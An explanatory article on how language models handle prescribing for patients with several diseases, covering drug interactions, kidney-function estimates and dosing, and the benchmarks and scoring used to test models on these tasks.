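# How language models fail at prescribing for patients with several diseases: drug interactions, kidney dosing and multi-step clinical reasoning

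## Why is prescribing for several diseases at once hard?

Researchers have tested large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on a growing range of prescribing tasks. Patients with several diseases are among the hardest cases. A drug that treats one illness may worsen another or interact badly with a drug the patient already takes, and a dose that is safe for most adults may harm someone with weakened kidneys. The prescriber has to consider all of these risks together when choosing a drug and its dose.

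### Several diseases, several drugs

Multimorbidity means two or more long-term conditions in one patient. Harsh, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse Drug Reactions and Drug Interactions in Multimorbid Patients*, distinguish it from comorbidity, in which other diseases accompany a main one, because in multimorbidity no disease is the main one. They note that clinical trials under-represent these patients, so much of the evidence for any one drug comes from people with fewer other illnesses.

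Patients with several diseases usually take several drugs, which is known as polypharmacy. The term has no standard definition, but the World Health Organization describes it as typically the routine use of five or more medicines (quoted in Chen and Tao, 2026, *Artificial intelligence–driven risk prediction of polypharmacy in older adults*). In the United States, the share of people aged 65 and over who take that many rose from 24% in 2000 to more than 40% in 2020, according to a study cited in *The problem with polypharmacy*, published by the Association of American Medical Colleges. The number of drugs is a crude guide to danger because, as Chen and Tao point out, some patients do well on many well-chosen drugs, while others are harmed by a few that combine badly.

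A drug–drug interaction is a change in one drug's effect or blood level that another drug causes. Pharmacologists distinguish two mechanisms:

- In a pharmacokinetic interaction, one drug changes how much of another is in the blood. Several statins leave the body through a liver enzyme called CYP3A4. Some antibiotics of the macrolide family, and some antifungals, block that enzyme, so the statin builds up and can cause severe muscle breakdown.
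- In a pharmacodynamic interaction, blood levels need not change at all. The effects of the two drugs add up or oppose each other. Ramipril, a blood pressure and heart drug of the ACE inhibitor class, and spironolactone, a potassium-sparing diuretic, both make the body retain potassium, and too much potassium can disturb the heartbeat. Donepezil, for dementia, and oxybutynin, for an overactive bladder, act in opposite directions on the same chemical messenger, so each can weaken the other.

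The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of drugs. Each of *n* drugs can pair with *n* − 1 others, and halving the product avoids counting every pair twice, which gives the formula that Ahmad Zuber, Che Roos and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic and stochastic interventions in reducing drug–drug interactions in inappropriate prescribing*, use:

number of pairs = *n*(*n* − 1) / 2

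A patient taking five drugs has 10 pairs that could interact, and a patient taking ten has 45. Most of those pairs are harmless, but someone has to check them. Some risks also appear only when three drugs are taken together, and ten drugs make 120 groups of three.

Drugs can also conflict with diseases. Pioglitazone lowers blood sugar in type 2 diabetes but makes the body retain fluid, which can worsen heart failure. A check that only compares pairs of drugs cannot find this kind of drug–disease conflict. A contraindication is a condition or circumstance in which a drug should not be used. Many conflicts are weaker and call for a lower dose, extra blood tests or a good reason to prescribe the drug anyway.

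### The lists behind the tests

Geriatricians have collected the commonest of these conflicts into explicit lists, and researchers often take the right answers for their tests from them. The best known in the United States is the Beers Criteria, which Mark Beers and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, drew up in 1991 for nursing home residents. A panel of the American Geriatrics Society now maintains it. The 2023 edition, *American Geriatrics Society 2023 updated AGS Beers Criteria®* (2023), covers people of 65 and over and has five parts:

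- drugs that most older adults should avoid
- drugs to avoid in certain diseases, such as pioglitazone in symptomatic heart failure
- drugs to use with caution
- drug–drug interactions, including any combination of three or more sedating or otherwise brain-active drugs from a set list of classes
- drugs to avoid or reduce when kidney function is low

Each entry has separate ratings for the quality of the evidence and the strength of the recommendation. The panel calls the criteria "a blunt instrument". They do not apply in hospice or at the end of life, where the aims of treatment differ. "Avoid" means avoid except in unusual circumstances, and it is an absolute contraindication only where the drug's official label makes it one. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions with agreed answers, has to count each answer as right or wrong. A test-writer who turns "avoid" into "never"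 will therefore mark some defensible prescriptions as errors.

The European counterpart is STOPP/START (Screening Tool of Older Persons' Prescriptions and Screening Tool to Alert to Right Treatment). STOPP lists drugs that a prescriber should question, and START lists treatments that a patient probably needs but is not getting. Breaches of such lists are common. *Advanced Drug Delivery Strategies in Geriatric Patients with Polypharmacy* summarises a 2023 meta-analysis by Tian and colleagues that found potentially inappropriate medicines in 36.7% of older adults across 17 countries.

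For kidney disease, benchmark authors also use clinical guidelines from KDIGO (Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes), an international body. KDIGO sorts chronic kidney disease into stages, partly by how fast the kidneys filter blood.

### Kidney function and the dose

Many drugs are renally cleared, meaning they leave the body mainly through the kidneys. When kidney function declines, these drugs stay in the body longer, and each new dose adds to what is left of the last. Harsh and colleagues name digoxin, the aminoglycoside antibiotics and metformin as drugs that accumulate this way in older people, sometimes without obvious kidney disease. Prescribers usually lower the dose or leave more time between doses.

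Doctors rarely measure kidney function directly. They estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that the kidneys clear, so that its level in the blood rises as they fail. But a small, old person makes less creatinine than a young, muscular one, and the same blood level can therefore mean very different kidneys. The Cockcroft-Gault formula corrects for this. It gives creatinine clearance (CrCl), in millilitres of blood per minute:

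CrCl = (140 − age) × weight in kg / (72 × creatinine in mg/dL), × 0.85 for a woman

A creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL corresponds to a CrCl of about 69 mL/min in a 40-year-old man who weighs 80 kg, but about 26 mL/min in a 79-year-old woman who weighs 58 kg.

Laboratories report a different number, the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR). The equation in common use, CKD-EPI 2021, takes creatinine, age and sex but leaves out weight, and it gives its result for a standard body surface of 1.73 m². For a woman whose creatinine is above 0.7 mg/dL it reads:

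eGFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.7)^−1.2 × 0.9938^age × 1.012

CrCl and eGFR are easy to confuse because both estimate kidney function and both often appear as "mL/min". Researchers developed the Cockcroft-Gault equation for CrCl in the 1970s from a small group of men, according to the National Kidney Foundation's *Medication Dosing and Kidney Disease* (2026). Newer eGFR equations are based on larger and more varied groups. Many health systems now prefer eGFR for dosing, though the foundation says clinicians may first need to adjust it for the patient's actual body size, because drug clearance depends on that patient's own kidney function. Many drug labels still give their limits in CrCl. The Beers kidney table uses CrCl for nearly every drug but eGFR for the muscle relaxant baclofen.

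### One patient, three antibiotics

Suppose that the woman of 79 has heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots and strokes) and type 2 diabetes. She takes ramipril, spironolactone, warfarin to prevent clots, and metformin for her diabetes. Now she develops a urinary infection. Her kidney estimates are:

CrCl = (140 − 79) × 58 / (72 × 1.6) × 0.85 ≈ 26 mL/min

eGFR = 142 × (1.6 / 0.7)^−1.2 × 0.9938^79 × 1.012 ≈ 33 mL/min/1.73 m²

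Many dosing rules change at 30, and her two results fall on opposite sides of it. Adjusting the eGFR for her body size does not resolve this, because if she is 160 cm tall, her body surface area is about 1.61 m² and her adjusted eGFR is about 30.

Her spironolactone is a problem even before anyone adds an antibiotic. The 2023 Beers Criteria advise against it when CrCl is below 30, because of the potassium risk, though a cardiologist might still keep it for her heart and test her potassium often. The kidneys clear metformin, but it is not in the Beers kidney table, which the panel warns is incomplete. A program that checked only this table would therefore pass metformin without checking it against her kidney function.

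#### Trimethoprim

Trimethoprim interacts with her heart drugs ramipril and spironolactone because all three reduce the amount of potassium the kidneys excrete. The US label for trimethoprim with sulfamethoxazole, a common combination tablet, warns that even recommended doses may raise potassium in people who have poor kidneys or take other potassium-raising drugs, as the text on the drug-label site NDCList shows. She is in both groups. The combination tablet would also interact with her warfarin, according to the Beers panel.

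Even the dose of trimethoprim alone depends on the country. US label text on Medthority, a site for health professionals, halves the usual 100 mg every 12 hours to 50 mg when CrCl is between 15 and 30. UK product text on the same site sets the usual dose at 200 mg twice daily, with no reduction if eGFR is over 30. With her CrCl and eGFR, she would get 100 mg a day under the US text and 400 mg a day under the UK text.

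#### Nitrofurantoin

Poor kidney function makes nitrofurantoin both less effective and riskier, and lowering the dose does not solve this. The drug works only in the urine, where it collects. As the kidneys fail, less of it reaches the bladder and more stays in the blood, according to New Zealand's medicines regulator (Medsafe, 2015). The risks include nerve damage in the limbs, according to the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service.

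Official limits for the drug differ widely. The US label, whose June 2025 revision appears in PrescriberPoint's *Nitrofurantoin (monohydrate/macrocrystals)* (2025), lists a CrCl under 60 as a contraindication. The Beers panel sets its limit at a CrCl of 30. The UK regulator uses eGFR instead and sets the limit at 45 in *Nitrofurantoin now contraindicated in most patients with an estimated glomerular filtration rate*. It makes an exception for patients with an eGFR of 30 to 44, who may take a short course of three to seven days for a lower urinary infection with suspected or proven multidrug-resistant bacteria if the benefit outweighs the risk. With an eGFR of 33, she could qualify for this exception. For a patient with a CrCl of 45, the US label rules the drug out but the Beers limit allows it, so the correct answer to an exam question about that patient would depend on which source the answer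 key used.

#### Ciprofloxacin

Ciprofloxacin can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause bleeding. According to the US label text on DrugCentral, a drug database, the INR (international normalised ratio, a blood test of how slowly the blood clots) should be checked frequently during treatment and shortly after it. The label also lists the infection and the patient's age and general state as affecting the risk, so nobody can say exactly how much of a rise in INR is due to the antibiotic. The Beers panel advises avoiding the combination where possible.

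The boxed warning in RemedyRepack's *CIPROFLOXACIN tablets, for oral use* (2026) also reserves the drug for patients with no alternative when the bladder infection is uncomplicated. According to the label text in PrescriberPoint's *Ciprofloxacin Prescribing Information*, the risk of tendon rupture rises after age 60, and kidney failure may raise it too. She also needs a longer gap between doses because of her kidney function. The US dosing table in VIP Petcare's *Ciprofloxacin Tablets 500mg 100 Count* (2023), a copy of the label for human use, gives 250–500 mg every 18 hours at a CrCl of 5 to 29, and every 12 hours at 30 to 50.

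Replacing warfarin with a newer anticoagulant so that this woman could take ciprofloxacin would add other kidney limits. The Beers panel advises against dabigatran below a CrCl of 30 and recommends a lower dose of rivaroxaban between 15 and 50. It removed its kidney restriction on apixaban in 2023. The panel also advises against starting warfarin in most new patients, but it considers long-term users who are stable on the drug separately. Whether warfarin is a good choice for her therefore depends partly on how long she has taken it.

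The table below shows the result of applying each kidney rule to her CrCl (26) and to her eGFR (33). The correct column for each rule is the one for the measure that rule uses.

| Rule | Measure it uses | Outcome at 26 | Outcome at 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spironolactone, Beers | CrCl | Avoid | No kidney limit |
| Trimethoprim, US label | CrCl | 50 mg every 12 hours | 100 mg every 12 hours |
| Trimethoprim, UK text | eGFR | 200 mg twice daily for 3 days, then half | 200 mg twice daily |
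| Nitrofurantoin, US label | CrCl | Contraindicated | Contraindicated |
| Nitrofurantoin, UK regulator | eGFR | Contraindicated | Short course possible for resistant bacteria |
| Ciprofloxacin, US label | CrCl | 250–500 mg every 18 hours | 250–500 mg every 12 hours |

In five of the six rows, using the wrong estimate changes the prescription. A model can get every limit in the table right and still give a wrong dose because it compared the limit with the wrong estimate.

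Each of the three antibiotics could be used in some circumstances, but the case as described does not contain enough facts to choose between them. A prescriber would want to know her potassium and INR, and whether the infection has reached her kidneys, which would make nitrofurantoin unsuitable. A urine culture would show which drugs the bacteria resist. Her creatinine may also be misleading, because infection and dehydration can cause a sudden drop in kidney function that later recovers. A dose based on a reading taken during the illness may soon be too low. Most of this work is applying known rules to one patient, and when a model reviewed real patients' records, most of its failures were in fitting its answers to the patient's context.

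### Language models and how tests score them

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function, trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. Further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions. Unless its developers connect it to a drug database or a calculator, it answers from patterns it learned in training. By contrast, Ahmad Zuber and colleagues call older prescribing software deterministic because it follows fixed rules, such as showing an alert whenever drugs A and B appear together.

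Studies of both kinds of system use the same few scores. Suppose a patient takes ten drugs, which make 45 pairs to check, and five of those pairs are dangerous. A model flags eight pairs, and four of those are dangerous.

- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real problems that the model finds. Here it is 4 out of 5, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of harmless items that the model leaves alone. Of the 40 safe pairs it wrongly flagged four, so specificity is 36 out of 40, or 90%.
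- Precision is the share of the model's alarms that are correct: 4 out of 8, or 50%.
- F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low whenever either of them is low. Here it is about 0.62.

Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are right, can mislead when problems are rare. This model judged 40 of the 45 pairs correctly, or 89%. A model that flagged nothing would also score 89% while missing every dangerous pair.

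Some benchmarks require a whole set of choices, such as every drug that a patient should start or stop. Under exact-match scoring, a model gets credit only if the entire set is right, so the model above would score zero on this patient. Scores fall quickly as the number of decisions grows. If a model gets each of ten decisions right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all ten right in only about 35% of cases. A model with an exact-match score of 35% in one study can therefore be as good as a model with 90% accuracy per decision in another.

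## How well do language models detect drug interactions and contraindications?

The simplest test of a model's drug knowledge is to name two drugs, or a short list, and ask whether they interact. Results vary widely with the form of the question. In tests between 2023 and early 2026, models found from less than a tenth to nearly all of the known interactions, and some of the models that found the most also warned about many harmless pairs.

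### Early chatbot studies

*The Capability of ChatGPT in Predicting and Explaining Common Drug-Drug Interactions* (Juhi, Pipil and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT on 40 interactions that were already in the medical literature. The list included no harmless drug pairs, so the test could not show whether ChatGPT reports interactions that don't exist.

Later that year, Sulaiman, Shaba and colleagues (2023), in *Screening the Drug-Drug Interactions Between Antimicrobials and Other Prescribed Medications*, ran 414 prescriptions through Google's chatbot Bard and through Lexicomp, a commercial interaction database. The two agreed on risk barely more often than expected by chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.01 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), according to the review *Large language models facilitating modern molecular biology and novel drug development*. The review also describes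 a comparison of several chatbots in which Microsoft's Bing did best, with 78.8% accuracy and 76.9% specificity.

Other early results were mixed. *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models* (Blotske, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies of real medication lists in which models detected 75.6% to 100% of interactions but judged their severity poorly. *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* (Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Bischof and colleagues in which ChatGPT gave inconsistent answers to 90% of repeated prompts and found only 80 interactions, while conventional software found 280. These studies used different drugs, prompts and answer keys, so it is hard to judge any one model from the spread in results.

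### Eighteen models on the same pairs

*LLMs for Drug-Drug Interaction Prediction* (De Vito, Ferrucci and Angelakis, 2025) tested 18 models on the same 1,090 drug pairs. Half were listed as interactions in DrugBank, a large drug database, and half were not listed in any of the study's sources. For each pair, the model received the drugs' names, their chemical structures written as text, and the genes and organisms they act on, and had to answer "interaction" or "no interaction".

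Without extra training, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate, at 73.6%. When it reported an interaction, it was right 88.6% of the time, but it found only 54.1% of the listed interactions. Gemini 1.5 Pro found 59.3% and GPT-4o 57.3%. Among the smaller models, Granite 3.1 8B found only 6.4%. LLaMA 3.2 3B found 99.8%, but only because it answered "interaction" almost every time, and its accuracy was 50.1%, about the same as random guessing.

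The researchers then fine-tuned five models, training them further on examples of the task. After 1,000 examples, GPT-4o reached 92.6% accuracy and the much smaller Phi-3.5 reached 91.3%. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method that used only the drugs' target genes, reached 92.5%, but it was trained on nearly two million drug pairs. On 13 outside datasets, Phi-3.5 missed fewer interactions than the regression (97.8% average sensitivity against 92.5%) but was less accurate overall (88.1% against 91.8%).

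These scores do not carry over directly to patients. Some of the alarms counted as wrong may have been right, because an unlisted pair is not necessarily safe. The even split between interacting and non-interacting pairs also inflates precision, because most pairs in a real medication list are harmless. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's figures imply that it flagged about 7% of the unlisted pairs. At those rates, for a patient on ten drugs with five dangerous pairs among the 45 possible pairs, it would raise about three correct alarms and three false ones, and miss two dangerous pairs. Its precision would fall from 89% to about 50%.

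### Finding the pair in a list

Blotske and colleagues tested what happens as the list grows. They wrote 750 scenarios, which three pharmacists checked, and took the severity of each interaction from Lexicomp's scale:

- A: no known interaction
- B: no action needed
- C: monitor the patient
- D: consider changing the treatment
- X: avoid the combination

The study tested GPT-4o-mini, MedGemma-27B and LLaMA3-70B, none of which was among the strongest models available when the study came out in December 2025. In the first task, the models saw two drugs with a severity category and judged whether the category was correct. When it was correct, they recognised this only 38.2% to 61.7% of the time. In the second task, they chose which of two drugs interacted with a third, with an accuracy of 81.5% to 86.6%. In the third, they identified the one interacting pair in a list of four to six drugs, with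 an accuracy of 68.6% to 80.0%.

The first task had the fewest drugs and the worst results, probably because it required the exact severity. The second offered only two choices, so guessing would have scored 50%. The longest lists had six drugs, which make 15 possible pairs, so even a score of 68.6% on them reflects real knowledge. But the models still failed on roughly a fifth to a quarter of the lists with a category X pair, where a miss is most dangerous. Every list contained exactly one interacting pair, so the test could not show whether a model would report an interaction in a safe list.

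Models also had trouble rating severity in ChiDrug, a Chinese benchmark built from official drug leaflets and introduced in *Should I Believe in What Medical AI Says?* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It has 1,617 questions in which the model rates the risk of combining two drugs as high, medium or low. The best of 13 models, XiaoYi, got 63.3% right, where guessing would give about 33%. XiaoYi's narrow lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet (60.7%) may not show that it is better at the task, because iFlytek makes XiaoYi, employs the researchers and also makes Spark, the model that wrote the questions.

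### Surgical wards and transplant medicine

*Improving Drug–Drug Interaction Detection in Surgical Inpatients* (Sivakumar, Ajeet Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared Katana AI, a language model specialised for healthcare, with ChatGPT and with pharmacists. The study used real medication charts from 39 surgical inpatients, collected between September 2025 and February 2026 and listing 293 medicines in total. The answer key was the British National Formulary, the standard UK drug reference.

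Katana flagged 125 interactions, of which 117 were correct, a precision of 93.6%. Precision was 85.9% for pharmacists and "substantially lower" for ChatGPT. Katana took 32 seconds on average and the pharmacists 227. Few of Katana's alarms were false, but precision does not measure how many interactions it missed. Its advantage over pharmacists is also uncertain with so few patients (p = 0.041). The answer key was a reference book, which may favour a model trained on such texts over a pharmacist who thinks about what matters for the patient.

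General-purpose models did better on questions about kidney transplants. Transplant patients take drugs such as tacrolimus to stop the immune system rejecting the new organ. The gap between too little and too much tacrolimus is narrow, and several common drugs change its blood level. Kudaş (2026), in *Can we trust chatbots for tacrolimus?*, asked GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1, Gemini and Claude 150 questions each. Two transplant pharmacists and a physician scored the 600 answers without knowing which model had written them.

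Between 85.3% and 91.3% of each model's answers were accurate and specific enough to act on. Raters judged 1.3% to 4.7% of answers, or two to seven per model, unsafe because of a factual error. The rest were safe but too vague to use, more often on questions about interactions and dosing than on questions about how a drug works. The standard questions came from guidelines and reference works, and answering them is much easier than picking the relevant interaction out of a patient's chart.

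### Contraindications

The abstract of *Comparative Analysis of Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems in Solving Clinical Pharmacy Problems* (2025) reports that 75% of models omitted critical contraindications. Researchers in a hospital pharmacy department in Zhengzhou, China, put 48 questions to eight chatbots on 20 February 2025, and six clinical pharmacists scored the answers. Ten of the questions were prescriptions to check for errors.

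The 75% comes from one of those prescriptions. The patient, a 61-year-old man, had tuberculosis affecting the brain. He also had optic neuritis, an inflammation of the nerve behind the eye, and his prescription included ethambutol, a tuberculosis drug that can damage that nerve. Six of the eight systems, all except Qwen and DeepSeek-R1, missed the problem. The 75% is therefore the share of systems that failed one question, but the paper later wrongly calls it "a contraindication omission rate of 75% in Prescription Review tasks".

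On the other prescriptions that the paper describes, the number of systems that caught the error ranged from none to five:

| Prescription | Error | Systems that caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Levofloxacin for a boy of 16 with a dental abscess | Antibiotic class contraindicated under 18 | 5 of 8 |
| Ethambutol for a man with optic neuritis | May worsen his eyesight | 2 of 8 |
| Two blood pressure drugs for a woman of 71 with "prostatic hyperplasia" | Impossible diagnosis, since women have no prostate | 1 of 8 |
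| Diazepam for 10 days for insomnia | Exceeds China's 7-day limit | 0 of 8 |

The last two cases test knowledge of a Chinese regulation (diazepam) and whether the model detects a contradiction in the patient's record (prostate), so neither is a contraindication. The average scores barely reflect these failures because an inaccurate answer lost only three points out of ten. DeepSeek-R1 missed both errors and still averaged 9.4 on the ten prescriptions.

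ChiDrug gives a broader estimate, using 659 multiple-choice questions about which patients should not take a drug. The best model, GLM4, answered 71.0% of them correctly, compared with 94.2% of questions about how drugs work.

### The same pair in reverse order

The interaction between two drugs is the same whichever is listed first, but a language model reads its input in sequence and may give different answers for (A, B) and (B, A). *MARD* (Riyazat, Lelo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens when a model has to explain the interaction as well as detect it.

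The task was to sort each interaction into one of seven families, such as changes in how the body breaks a drug down, and to say which drug acts on which. For example, the antifungal voriconazole blocks the breakdown of the cancer drug axitinib, so axitinib builds up. The right answer is that the first drug acts on the second if the question lists voriconazole first, and the reverse if it lists axitinib first, but the family is the same either way. A prescriber needs to know the direction to decide which drug's dose to lower.

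The researchers trained a small model, with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), to imitate larger ones. It gave inconsistent answers for 51.4% of pairs, a figure that does not apply to GPT-4o or Claude. Training it on both orders of every pair cut the rate to 24.9%, and further training and voting among several answers cut it to about 10%.

A consistent answer can still be wrong. In one test, the trained model chose the correct family in both orders for 47.5% of pairs and the same wrong family in both orders for 43.4%. Larger models also did poorly. On about 500 pairs from each of three test sets, GPT-4o's F1, averaged across the seven families, was 0.45 to 0.47, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 0.49 to 0.56.

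### False alarms and alert fatigue

Hospitals already use rule-based checkers that look up each pair of drugs in a database. These checkers give the same answer every time, regardless of which drug is entered first. Blotske and colleagues note that they never miss an interaction in their database. They cannot warn about pairs that the database doesn't include.

Ceylan and colleagues compared ChatGPT-5 with one such checker, from the clinical reference UpToDate, in 101 intensive-care patients in Türkiye in September 2025. They gave the model each patient's drug list and told it to report only interactions in categories D and X. The patients took about eight drugs each, which makes 28 pairs. ChatGPT-5 flagged about seven pairs per patient, while UpToDate put about one in those categories. UpToDate rated ChatGPT-5's 726 alerts as follows:

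| UpToDate's rating | Alerts from ChatGPT-5 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 349 | 48% |
| B, no action needed | 35 | 5% |
| C, monitor | 262 | 36% |
| D, consider changing treatment | 59 | 8% |
| X, avoid | 21 | 3% |

Only 80 of the alerts, or 11%, were for pairs also rated serious in UpToDate. Despite the extra warnings, ChatGPT-5 missed 25 interactions in category D. UpToDate can be wrong, and interaction databases disagree with each other. The researchers also did not count some deliberate combinations, such as two or three blood pressure drugs, as interactions, which may account for some of the 349.

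The paper's headline figures, 69.8% sensitivity and 52.4% specificity, show how often ChatGPT-5 and UpToDate agreed on category D rather than X in 84 patients, not how well ChatGPT-5 detected interactions. The calculation also appears to be reversed. UpToDate assigned D to 54 patients and ChatGPT-5 did the same for 44 of them, which gives a sensitivity of 81.5%, the number the paper reports as precision. A study by Tayeb and colleagues, which Ceylan and colleagues cite, measured detection in 500 standardised oral-surgery cases. ChatGPT-5 detected 98.0% of the interactions in categories D and X, but its specificity was only 56.7%.

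False alarms matter because they lead to alert fatigue, in which clinicians respond less to a type of alert after seeing it many times. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* warns that fatigue with one type of alert can spread to others. Rule-based checkers already cause a great deal of alert fatigue. Riyazat and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 16 studies in which prescribers overrode 90% of interaction alerts. Prescribers override these alerts mainly because they consider them irrelevant, according to *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms*.

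Doctors who override a drug interaction alert may still have considered the danger. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, examined 7,098 alerts at a Saudi hospital, of which doctors overrode 92.2%. Their most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27.1%) as recommended. Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues (2022), in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, found that doctors at another large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts for very severe interactions. Pharmacists there recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed.

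Nearly half of that hospital's alerts concerned one combination, a newer anticoagulant with a low-molecular-weight heparin. The software produced false alarms because it searched over too long a period and ignored facts about the patient, such as the QTc interval, a heart-rhythm measurement that shows whether certain drugs are risky. A language model could in principle read such facts in the patient's notes and suppress the alerts that do not apply. In *Enhancing Medication Safety with LLMs*, De Vito, Ferrucci and Angelakis built a system that does this for past reactions to drugs and tested it on 1,000 invented cases. They estimate that it would cut interrupting alerts by 50.2%. In the intensive-care study, ChatGPT-5 had no notes to read. Used this way, it would have added several alerts per patient to a system whose alerts doctors already mostly override.

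### From pairs to a whole patient

A model can score highly on drug pairs without being tested on much of what makes a prescription safe. Ceylan and colleagues gave ChatGPT-5 no doses, kidney results or diagnoses, and suggest that this partly explains the false alarms. Without this information, a model can also miss real dangers, such as the kidney-function limit on nitrofurantoin for the 79-year-old woman. A check of drug pairs also cannot find a missing treatment, such as an anticoagulant that a patient with atrial fibrillation needs.

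Riyazat and colleagues assembled 5,000 sets of three drugs but scored the model on the three pairs within each set, where its F1 was 0.481. This does not measure whether the model can detect a danger that exists only when a patient takes all three drugs.

After identifying an interaction, the prescriber still has to decide what to do about it. With warfarin and ciprofloxacin, the choice between another antibiotic and more frequent INR tests depends on the infection and on what else the patient can take. *Comparative Analysis of Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems in Solving Clinical Pharmacy Problems* describes a model that correctly named an interaction but advised the reader to "monitor during use" when the patient needed to stop the drug immediately. A test that covers only whether two drugs interact would miss this error.

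## Can models estimate kidney function and set the right dose?

Setting a dose for a patient with weak kidneys takes several steps, and a mistake in an early step carries through to the prescription. Models from late 2025 did most of the calculation correctly when researchers gave them the formula, but they sometimes took the wrong numbers from the patient's record. Studies of dosing advice, mostly on older or free chatbots, found many wrong doses and advice that changed greatly when someone repeated the question.

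### The steps of a kidney dose

The 79-year-old woman in the earlier example weighs 58 kg and has a creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL. Under the US label, her ciprofloxacin dose depends on her CrCl. The table lists each step in working out the dose and a possible error at that step, assuming all the other steps are done correctly.

| Step | Correct result | Possible error | Effect of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
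| Find creatinine and weight | 1.6 mg/dL, 58 kg | Takes a creatinine of 1.2 from before the infection | CrCl of 35, dose every 12 hours |
| Choose the formula | Cockcroft-Gault | Uses the eGFR | 33, dose every 12 hours |
| Calculate | CrCl of 26 | Leaves out the factor of 0.85 for women | CrCl of 31, dose every 12 hours |
| Find the dosing band | 5 to 29 | Uses trimethoprim's band, which halves the dose | 125–250 mg every 12 hours |
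| Adjust the dose | 250–500 mg every 18 hours | Halves the dose and also lengthens the gap | 125–250 mg every 18 hours |

Using the old creatinine, using the eGFR or forgetting the factor for women would each put her estimated kidney function above 30 and give her 50% more ciprofloxacin per day than the label advises. The wrong estimates all look plausible, so a doctor reading only the final answer would have little reason to doubt it.

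*From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) lists similar errors in its classification of models' mistakes, including using yesterday's creatinine and omitting the factor for women, as well as confusing units. Many laboratories report creatinine in micromoles per litre, and 1.6 mg/dL is about 141 in those units. A model that put 141 into the formula as mg/dL would calculate a CrCl of 0.3 mL/min. This error is easier to spot because such a low result would mean that her kidneys had almost stopped working.

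The weight can be just as hard to choose as the creatinine. Fat produces very little creatinine, so using a heavy patient's actual weight can overestimate kidney function. Prescribers often use an ideal weight calculated from height instead, or an adjusted weight, which is the ideal weight plus 40% of the excess. If the same woman were 160 cm tall and weighed 100 kg, her CrCl would be 45 with her actual weight, 32 with her adjusted weight and 24 with her ideal weight. Unless a question specifies which weight to use, the Cockcroft-Gault equation therefore has three possible results for her, two above 30 and one below.

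### MedCalc-Bench

The most widely used test of these calculations is *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024). It has 1,047 cases, each with a patient note and a question whose answer is one number, such as the patient's CrCl. The notes average about 530 words. The questions cover 55 calculators popular on MDCalc, a website for clinicians. Of these, 36 use equations and 19 add up points for risk factors or symptoms.

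MedCalc-Bench includes the kidney formulas among its equations. Its two "dosage" calculators convert doses between similar drugs, such as opioids, and do not adjust for kidney function. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can find the values, recall the formula and calculate, but not whether it can use CrCl to set a dose.

For most equations, an answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the answer key. GPT-4, the best of the eight models in the 2024 study, got 20.8% right when it gave only a final answer. It got 37.9% right when it wrote out its reasoning, and 50.9% when the prompt also included a worked example for the same calculator.

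Khandekar and colleagues had GPT-4 sort the wrong answers by the earliest error in each, and its sorting agreed with human checks in 89% of a sample of 200. Without a worked example, 57% of GPT-4's wrong answers began with the wrong formula or rule, 30% with a wrong value from the note and 13% with bad arithmetic. With the example, the share that began with the wrong formula or rule fell to 40%, and the share that began with bad arithmetic rose to 33%.

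Later scores depend heavily on how researchers ran the test. *MedCalc-R1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 74.0% for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The same model scored 48.1% and 34.8% in two other evaluations, which used different versions of the data or different prompts. In the 74.0% run, it got 93.4% of physical measurements right but only 67.5% of laboratory calculations, the category that includes Cockcroft-Gault.

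#### How close is close enough?

A model can make mistakes in its calculation and still get an answer within the 5% margin. Wang, Xia and colleagues removed 108 faulty cases and graded the formula, the values, the arithmetic and the final answer separately, counting a case as correct only if all four were right. GPT-4o's score fell from 62.7% to 43.6%.

Part of the fall may come from stricter rounding, because the new rules allowed an error of only 0.005 in an answer with two decimal places. The difference between a CrCl of 26.05 and 26.10 would not change any dose. Another language model graded the answers. It agreed with experts on 98% of final answers but on only 78% of judgments about whether the values from the note were right. The experts agreed with each other on 85% of those judgments.

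Near a dosing limit, however, a 5% margin is too wide. If the correct CrCl is 30.3, the benchmark accepts anything from 28.8 to 31.8. An answer of 29 would count as correct but put the patient in the wrong dosing band for ciprofloxacin.

A correct calculation can also be a poor basis for a dose. In one case, an 87-year-old man weighed 48 kg and had a creatinine of 1.4. The answer key correctly applies the Cockcroft-Gault formula to get a CrCl of 25.2. But he had a high fever and a blood pressure of 66/40, so his kidney function was probably changing quickly. The formula assumes a stable creatinine, and creatinine takes days to build up in the blood after a sudden drop in kidney function.

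### Errors in the answer key

Two audits found that many of the benchmark's own answers were wrong. In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (March 2026), Krohn-Grimberghe checked the code for all 55 calculators against medical sources and fixed more than 20 errors, including wrong coefficients, wrong cut-offs and missing criteria. In one calculator, a misspelled variable name meant that patients with liver disease never got the points for it.

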